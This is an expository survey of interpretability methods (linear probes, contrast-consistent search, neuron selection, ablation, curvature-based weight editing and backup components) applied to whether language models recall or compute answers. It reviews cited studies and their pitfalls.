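The words still had most of their predictive power, although length did not. Out of 400 questions, the probe classified 15 more correctly than a classifier based on word counts. That classifier has to learn about each word separately, whereas a language model represents "triangle" and "hexagon" as related. The probe could therefore get the extra 15 questions right by being better at recognizing mathematics.

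The results by layer support this explanation. In the earliest layers, the difference-of-means direction already had an AUC of about 0.992, practically the same as that of word counts. The model cannot have worked through a GSM8K problem by then. Nabi thinks these layers still hold a lot of information about the surface form of the text, which seems right.

Hong and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had found superficial word patterns. They point out that the same direction separated the groups across subjects such as physics and history, across multiple-choice and open questions, and across languages including English and Chinese. These results count against an explanation based on particular words, because a classifier that had learned English words like "calculate" would be useless on Chinese text. They do much less to rule out an explanation based on the type of question,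 because a question can contain numbers or ask for a quantity in any language, and a model that handles several languages probably represents those properties in a similar way in all of them.

Nabi does "not dispute" that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, and found that one direction did as well as all 1,024 dimensions together. Nabi calls the second group "factual recall" rather than "memorization" because a model may infer the answer to a factual question, and may solve a mathematics problem from a memorized template. The study shows that the wording can account for almost all of a probe's success in data of this type. It does not settle what Hong and colleagues' direction represents, because it used another model and a different mix of datasets and made no interventions.

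Nabi also compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A new probe fitted to each version separated the groups almost perfectly, but the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees. A direction that separates reasoning from factual questions in one version of a model may therefore separate them poorly in the next. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, however, the direction for unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees with further training, and the old probe remained about as accurate.

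That study also describes a problem similar to the one with labels. It cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and that simple word-count classifiers performed as well. The study tested probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful.

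XSTest suggests how to improve the experiment on reasoning and memory. The memory questions should include many that contain numbers, such as "What treaty was signed in 1648?", and the reasoning questions should include puzzles without numbers, such as knights and knaves. If one direction still separated the two groups, word patterns would be a much less likely explanation. But the labels would still describe the questions, so the test would not establish how the model answered any one of them.

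### Information that the model had no use for

Before chatbots, researchers often probed models trained on a single task. A popular task was natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers could use probes to read the tense of the main verb from these models, and many took such results as evidence that the models relied on tense to do the task.

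Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this inference by making tense useless for the model's task. From a large inference dataset, they selected the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained one model on these pairs, and it could not use tense to tell implication from contradiction because the tense never varied. They trained a second model on an equally large random sample of the full dataset, then probed both models for tense.

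The probes did about equally well whether or not the property they read had been useful in training. For one type of model, a probe read tense with 82.79% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.93% when it had been useful. Guessing would have given 50%. The results were similar for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural (78.81% and 79.53%) and for its object (75.48% and 76.11%). The researchers made sure the probe's training and test sets did not share the relevant words, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorizing which verbs are in the past tense.

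Much of the information about tense came from the models' starting word vectors, which had been trained on other text and already encoded a lot of grammar. When Ravichander and colleagues instead trained the models on the full dataset with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and accuracy was again almost the same whether or not the task could have involved tense.

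The researchers then built an artificial task in which they controlled everything. The model saw two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a *c* at a random place, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models kept less of this useless information, which suggests that models retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

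These were small networks of a type that predates transformers, but the problem also occurs in transformers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) studied models that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe could read the state of the board from a one-layer model, but changing that information did not have the expected effect on the model's moves. The same kind of change did have the expected effect in a four-layer model. The probe's accuracy at the first layer was similar in both models, so a researcher could not have used it to determine which model relied on the board information.

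This error matters for the intermediate results that would distinguish computation from recall. Language models learn from varied text, in which representing 3 after "7 − 4" is often useful. A model may therefore represent the 3 whatever question follows, and still recall the 21 without using the 3.

### Many features that look like truth

The probes so far depended on labels that somebody supplied. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to do without them, so that a probe could find out what a model knows even when people do not know the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and creates two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". The researchers subtract the average activations of each group, so that the probe can't just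 read the final word. They then train a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, by minimizing

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5.

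The method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers were 67.2% correct after adjusting for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model did not drop. Burns and colleagues argued that the method could find truth because few other features in a model are consistent in the same way.

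Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the same requirement. Take whether the question has an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe could output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term is then

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0$$

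and the second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe gets a perfect score and knows nothing about cats.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe might not be able to express them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and looked for a direction that showed whether each review was positive. When they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many runs, the probe had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

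In a more realistic version, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the two words matched.

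They also tested a less explicit opinion. In a task about sorting texts by topic, the examples showed Alice, who dislikes capitalism, giving wrong answers whenever the text was about a company. The final text came with no answer from Alice. Almost half of the runs produced probes that gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics.

The consistency requirement appears to have contributed little to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and the two made similar predictions. The original results apparently depended mostly on the contrast between the "Yes" and "No" texts, which they think may still be useful. They also confirmed that the method performs well on ordinary prompts, and probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments.

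The Alice case suggests that probes could also mislead research on post-hoc rationalization. Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is 21" and a probe decodes 21 before the model begins its written reasoning. The model may have already settled on that answer, or the probe may have detected the user's opinion.

### Neurons that others could replace

The same lack of uniqueness affects attempts to find the neurons responsible for a behaviour. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six language models for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They measured how much each MLP neuron contributed as the model answered trivia questions, then trained a logistic probe to separate true answers from false ones. They trained the probe with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to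 exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

These neurons made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model. In Gemma 3 27B, they predicted false answers to new trivia questions with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that don't exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, their accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43.1%, lower than that of random neurons. When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

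Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and the prediction result held. In Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons had an AUC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, though only 0.63 on a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Turning the neurons off reduced accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small effect that turning off random neurons in the same layers did not reproduce. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so turning off hallucination neurons could lower accuracy by making the model less compliant and more likely to refuse. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the model had also become worse at unrelated tasks.

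What did not hold up was the idea that these particular neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it had not selected. An L1 penalty chooses almost arbitrarily in this situation. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, so that the probe's output depends only on the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2 = w$. For any split of a positive $w$ into two non-negative parts, the penalty is

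$$|w_1| + |w_2| = w$$

The probe can therefore put all the weight on either neuron without increasing the penalty, and tiny differences in the data determine which one it selects. The more common L2 penalty, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, is smallest when each neuron gets $w/2$. When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2 and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, the new set included at most 25% of the original neurons, and none of them for the search-engine questions.

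The selection also changed with the data. When Cavus and colleagues repeated it on random resamples of each training set, two selections shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three datasets. The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, and a probe trained on trivia worked well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.87). The datasets do seem to share a signal, but it is spread over many correlated neurons. Cavus and colleagues say that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claims.

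A list of "recall neurons" found by a sparse probe would need the same tests. Without them, a researcher might turn off the listed neurons, see little change, and conclude that the model had not recalled its answer, even though other neurons carried the same information.

### A probe that failed because of its labels

In the Othello case, researchers drew too strong a conclusion from a probe's failure. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. Its only input was lists of moves, and it learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

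Othello-GPT could not have been recalling whole games. Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, including on games with the missing opening. The model was therefore probably tracking the board, and the researchers trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty.

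Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, got the error rate down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues inferred that if the model represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form. When they changed the activations so that the nonlinear probe's output was a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the model was using the information the probe had found.

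*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%, slightly better than the nonlinear probe's accuracy on the old labels.

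The old labels were hard for a linear probe because the player to move changes every turn. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then

$$c = m \times t$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ cannot reproduce this product, for the same reason that it cannot tell odd sums from even ones. A linear probe could still recognize empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty over the course of a game, so a probe that recognized all of those and guessed the colour of every other disc would be right about 76% of the time. That is close to what the linear probes achieved.

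Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses the new direction by adding it to the residual stream to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, about the same as with the more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe (0.12). Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier study. The results strengthened its main claims, that the model represents the board and uses that representation, and only its inference from the failed linear probes was wrong.

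Ravichander and colleagues suggested that a negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. Othello-GPT is a good reason for caution about negative results, because linear probes that tested for the wrong thing missed information that the model represented linearly and used. Linear probes also fail on some long written reasoning, and the cause may be the same.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, in the second half of the game, probes could often read the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. If the model worked out the board and then the legal moves, the board should be readable first. They suggest that the model may have a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Yet changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in those positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. So a researcher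 who relies only on the order in which values become readable can wrongly conclude that the model didn't use an intermediate result.

### Four kinds of error

A researcher could make any of these errors when testing whether a model recalled or computed the answer to (7 − 4) × 7.

| Kind of error | How it could happen | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded label | The researcher labels arithmetic as "computed" and trivia as "recalled", and the probe recognizes arithmetic. | Train classifiers on the text alone, and use questions whose wording does not give away the label. |
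| Unused feature | The probe reads 3, but the model retrieved 21 directly. | Change the 3 and see whether the 21 changes. |
| Non-unique selection | The method picks one direction or a few neurons for recall, and many others fit the data as well. | Repeat the selection with other data, penalties and starting weights. |
| False negative | The model represents 3 in a form that the probe's labels do not match. | Try other labels and a nonlinear probe, then intervene on what they find. |

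A probe can make a recalled answer look computed by finding a 3 that the model doesn't use, or make a computed answer look recalled by missing a 3 that it does use. Improving the labels and repeating the selection takes only more data and more probes, but detecting an unused feature requires intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is to remove something from the model and see which tasks it can no longer do.

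## Ablation: what a collapse in performance shows

An ablation is the removal of part of a model. If a model needs the intermediate result 3 to compute (7 − 4) × 7 = 21, removing whatever carries the 3 should make it fail, while a model that retrieves 21 directly should still answer correctly. A sharp fall in performance on one kind of task after an ablation, called ablation collapse, is better evidence that the model uses the missing part than a successful probe is. But a collapse can have other causes, and a model can keep answering correctly after losing a part it normally uses.

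### What to put in place of the removed part

Nobody can leave a gap in a forward pass, because later layers do their arithmetic on whatever numbers they receive. Researchers therefore replace a component's output $a(x)$ with another value $\tilde a$. The usual choices are zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation:

$$\tilde a_{\text{zero}} = 0 \qquad\quad \tilde a_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i) \qquad\quad \tilde a_{\text{resample}} = a(x')$$

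The mean is the component's average output over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used 20,000 inputs, with a separate average for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other randomly chosen input, $x'$.

Suppose one number in an attention head's output is always between 4 and 6, and only the variation around 5 carries information. Zero ablation removes both the variation and the 5, which later layers may depend on. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes the variation. Resample ablation might insert 5.8, a normal value that carries information about the wrong question. Mean ablation can produce abnormal values too. If a head outputs +1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones, the average is near 0, a value the head never outputs.

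The abnormal values produced by zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components into states they never normally reach. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is the more aggressive method. How much this matters depends on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the damage from zero ablation and the damage from mean ablation had a correlation of 0.988 or higher in Llama and Mistral models, whose neurons have average activations close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

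The obvious control is to remove an equally large random part of the model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a collapse that passes this check. Zeroing five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut performance by about 41% on GSM8K and 60% on arithmetic, but by only 1% on general tasks. Mean ablation gave similar results, and removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6% on GSM8K and not at all on arithmetic. Other collapses differ less from their controls. When the study of syntactic agreement mean-ablated the 1% of units that responded most to grammar, accuracy on grammar fell by 7.88%, compared with 5.82% for random units. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral got much worse at logic problems whether the researchers removed heads that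 seemed to retrieve facts or heads with no known role.

### Removing a direction that a probe has found

Attention heads and MLP blocks carry many kinds of information at once, so removing a whole one is a blunt test for the 3. Researchers can instead remove a single direction $d$ from the residual stream by projection:

$$h' = h - \frac{d^\top h}{d^\top d}\, d$$

Afterwards $d^\top h' = 0$ for every input, so a probe that reads along $d$ gives every question the same score. For instance, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 1)$, the fraction is 7/2 and $h' = (-0.5, 0.5)$, so $d^\top h' = -0.5 + 0.5 = 0$.

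One projection rarely removes all the information, because a new probe may find it along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked whether the model could still perform its task, to test whether it uses the information that a probe can decode.

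Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 language model that learned to fill in missing words. In the main experiment, the words were visible, and BERT identified them from its last-layer vectors with about 94% accuracy. The table shows BERT's accuracy (in %) when the researchers removed grammatical information from those vectors, and when they removed the same number of random directions.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
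|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could identify where phrases begin, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Parts of speech were about as easy to identify, and removing them hurt performance a lot. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with the drop in performance, though six is a small sample.

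The last row shows why the random control is necessary. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, so hardly any information of any kind can have survived. Random removal was nearly as destructive, so the fall to 7% is weak evidence about grammar. The researchers also gave the missing labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. Accuracy returned to nearly its original level or higher for the other properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the projections had removed other information as well.

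A null result is also ambiguous. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them by the last one. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

The same problems would arise with the 3 in (7 − 4) × 7. If the model still answers 21 after the projection, it may have recalled the answer, or it may have used the 3 before the layer where the researcher removed it. If the model fails, it may have needed the 3, or the probe may have done the subtraction itself, so that the projection damaged the 7 and the 4, which a model needs even to look up a stored answer. Repeating the projection on (7 + 4) × 7 would help, because losing the difference should not matter there. (The same approach works for bridge entities, and is easiest to interpret in models with planted memories.)

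### Removing rarely used weights

Ablation can also target the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and then keeps fixed. This bears more directly on recall, since stored associations must be somewhere in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire looked for a way to remove memorized text from a model without first listing what it had memorized.

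Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is high when a model gives low probability to the word that actually comes next. After training, the model is near the bottom of a valley, where small changes to the weights make the loss go up. If the weights move a small distance $\epsilon$ in direction $v$, the loss rises by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, c_v$$

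where $c_v$ is the curvature in that direction. A high value means steep valley walls, so the model's predictions depend heavily on that combination of weights. In a flat direction, a small change makes little difference.

For a single memorized passage, some directions are very steep, because a small change along them can stop the model from reproducing the passage exactly. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 5 for all of them. The average curvature is 0.1 for the first and 5 for the second. So across a large dataset, a direction that serves one memory looks flat compared with one that many texts share.

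Merullo and colleagues measured this average on about 20 million tokens. Computing every curvature exactly would have been impractical, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, it needs only the typical patterns in the activations coming in ($v_j$, with strength $\mu_j$) and in the gradients at the output ($u_i$, with strength $\lambda_i$). Gradients measure how the loss responds to small changes. The matrix can then be written as

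$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

and the piece belonging to $u_i$ and $v_j$ has an approximate curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The researchers ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the top ones until they accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. The ranking itself needed no list of memorized texts, but they did use such texts to choose the layers and the 60%.

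They then compared the edited model with the original on memorized passages and a range of benchmarks.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (source text supplied) | 93–99% |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation. The share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text in general, as its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

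More surprisingly, the edit hurt mathematics more than factual recall. Accuracy on a benchmark of multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while accuracy on Boolean expressions such as "not True and False" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. If sensitivity to this edit measured recall, arithmetic would involve more recall than trivia does.

The edit seems to remove what the model rarely uses, so a fact that comes up often can survive it. Accuracy hardly changed for common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% of its original value for the CEOs of companies. The model must retrieve a country's largest city too, because it can't work out the answer from the rest of the question. So if an ability survives this edit, that doesn't prove the model computes its answers.

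### The sheep problem

Merullo and colleagues also give an example from GSM8K of how precise the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model correctly wrote that 4 × 20 = 80, 2 × 80 = 160, and 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. The edited model wrote the same text up to the last equals sign, then gave 220.

The edited model could still set up the problem and multiply, but it could not add the three numbers. Its written steps were identical to the original model's, so they contain no sign of how either model gets from 20 + 80 + 160 to a total. That step happened within the model both times. This doesn't make the steps a post-hoc rationalization, because both models may well have needed the written 80 and 160. It does show that a chain of thought can be a real part of the working and still leave open whether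 the model recalled or computed a particular step. (Most of the edited model's outputs may be less tidy, since the researchers say that not all were this similar to the original.)

They offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. A model of this size may have memorized the sums, in which case the edit deleted them along with the passages and quotations. Or precise calculation may need directions in the weights that the model uses for little else. Under the second explanation, the model could really be computing its answers. In the example with 1,000 texts, a mechanism that adds any two numbers would also score low if only a few of the texts contained sums. The average therefore can't be used to tell a memory that serves one text from a procedure that serves one uncommon task. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that flat directions might hold "precise and sophisticated structure".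 Researchers disagree about how models of this kind add.

Tests of another method, BalancedSubnet, suggest that recitation and arithmetic are at least partly separable. This earlier technique uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of training passages to 6.0% but left multistep arithmetic at 27.2%. It was much less effective on the quotations. The model could still complete 60.0% of them, so most of its memories may have remained intact.

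Some of the apparent gain in logic, from 76.4% to 81.2%, could come from errors that happen to cancel out, since there are only two possible answers. Merullo and colleagues give an example of improved reasoning in which the question is "False or not (True) and False" and the right answer is False. The original model answered True and the edited one False. But the edited model grouped the terms wrongly and also concluded that "False or not (True)" is True, and it got the right answer because these errors cancelled out.

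A follow-up suggests a way to test the two explanations of the arithmetic damage. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. When they kept only the 45 or so steepest directions in the first layer, the classifier did almost as well as before on photographs but got less than 30% of the noise images right. The same procedure in the last layer could not separate the two kinds of image. They also trained a classifier with 10% of its labels wrong. In one of its later layers, the separation was clear when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, and weaker when they used all the training data.

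The directions that count as flat therefore depend on the data used to measure curvature. If OLMo's curvature were measured only on arithmetic problems, any procedure used in every sum should be steep, while directions that each serve one stored sum should stay flat. An edit based on that ranking would delete stored sums but keep any general procedure.

### Double dissociation

When an ablation hurts arithmetic and spares logic, arithmetic may just be easier to break. A single wrong digit makes a sum wrong, whereas a model that guesses on true-or-false questions is right half the time. Researchers who study brain injuries face the same problem, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but not task B and another does the reverse. If A were just more fragile, no injury would impair B alone.

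Merullo and colleagues do not present their results this way, but their figures contain something close to a double dissociation (accuracy in %).

| Task | Original model | After the curvature edit | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Judging whether statements about sports are plausible | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

So fragility alone does not explain the loss of arithmetic. But the results do not show that one edit removed computation and the other removed recall, since both were meant to remove memorized text. BalancedSubnet also made the model produce nonsense on some inputs, which may be why the model did worse on sports. A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on partly different things, but we can't infer what those things are from the names of the tasks.

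In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) applied this design to recall and reasoning. They recorded activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, identified the layers, heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of question, and disabled each group in turn.

| Disabled part | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
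| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is the pattern that a double dissociation requires, and the study included a random control. But it had only 60 questions, 30 of each kind, so the falls of 15 and 14 percentage points each represent about four or five questions. Even if five answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a standard sign test would give p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

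The two sets of questions also differ in ways besides whether they require recall or reasoning. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning question is almost three times as long and contains its own answer, which the model could also retrieve from memory. Other reasoning questions are puzzles that require the model to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. Disabling parts of the model that handle long prompts or unfamiliar words could lower accuracy on the reasoning questions without affecting reasoning itself. Fartale and colleagues found that 74% of the model's attention heads responded differently to the two sets, as one would expect if the sets differed in many ways.

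The paper concludes that early layers mostly support recall and deep layers support reasoning. Its list of consistently specialized layers fits this poorly. With layers numbered from 0 to 27, the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, while the 15 recall layers include 17, 19 and 25. The paper describes experiments only on Qwen, although its abstract also mentions the Llama 3 and Mistral families. The model may have separate parts for recall and reasoning, but the study doesn't establish this.

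### Parts that many tasks share

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of this type, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers estimated which 0.1% of MLP neurons mattered most and replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a slightly altered question, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and 2.5% on tasks in different areas.

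The asymmetry held in both directions for all four areas, so it is far stronger evidence than a difference of four or five questions. But none of the four areas was factual recall, and a model could recall some answers and compute others in any of them. Averaging over formal reasoning also hides whether ablation affects arithmetic and logic differently, as it did in OLMo.

Results like these depend on the size of the parts that researchers remove. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts responsible for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They searched once among whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once among individual neurons. They then compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they zeroed that task's parts with how much it fell when they zeroed the parts for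 the other tasks.

Removing the whole heads and blocks identified for addition, for example, typically hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own. The difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to identify them. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were identified for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks.

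For most tasks, removing whole heads and blocks still did more damage than removing random ones, so they passed the usual control. But that control only shows that a part matters. To show that it matters specifically for one task, researchers also have to compare removing it with removing parts that matter for other tasks. Removing a "recall circuit" made of whole layers could do more damage than any random control just because everything the model does passes through those layers.

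Individual neurons are more specific to a task, but the ones that matter vary from question to question. Li and Subramani found the important neurons separately for each question and then listed those that recurred in at least half of a task's questions. The list typically covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for any one question. Removing the listed neurons lowered accuracy on the task, but the list is little help in explaining how the model reached one particular answer, which is what someone who suspects recall wants to know.

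### Backup components

Removing a part that the model uses sometimes has little effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 attention heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference. Those heads may do very little, or other heads may do more when one is missing.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that this happens during factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer, as measured by the logit lens. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced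 and the later layers run on the changed input. They used resample ablation with 15 other prompts because results from single replacements varied a lot.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because losing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the score of "baseball". Removing it might lower the final score by only 3, because later layers make up the other 7:

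$$\underbrace{-3}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-10}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{7}_{\text{compensation}}$$

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. Part of this compensation came from other attention layers. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score but lowered it less when the attention layer was missing.

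Earlier researchers had found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model also compensates and was trained without it. Compensation can also begin in the very next layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous one added. When they removed one layer's contribution, the next layer often added some of it back instead, most strongly in early layers. They caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts a model in a state that does not occur in normal use.

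McGrath and colleagues warn against treating part of a model as unimportant because removing it has little effect, and suggest that more important parts may be more likely to have backups. A backup might compute an answer that the model normally recalls, or the reverse. For example, a model could normally retrieve 12 × 12 = 144 but, with that memory removed, work it out from 12 × 10 and 12 × 2. The answer would stay the same, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been computing it all along.

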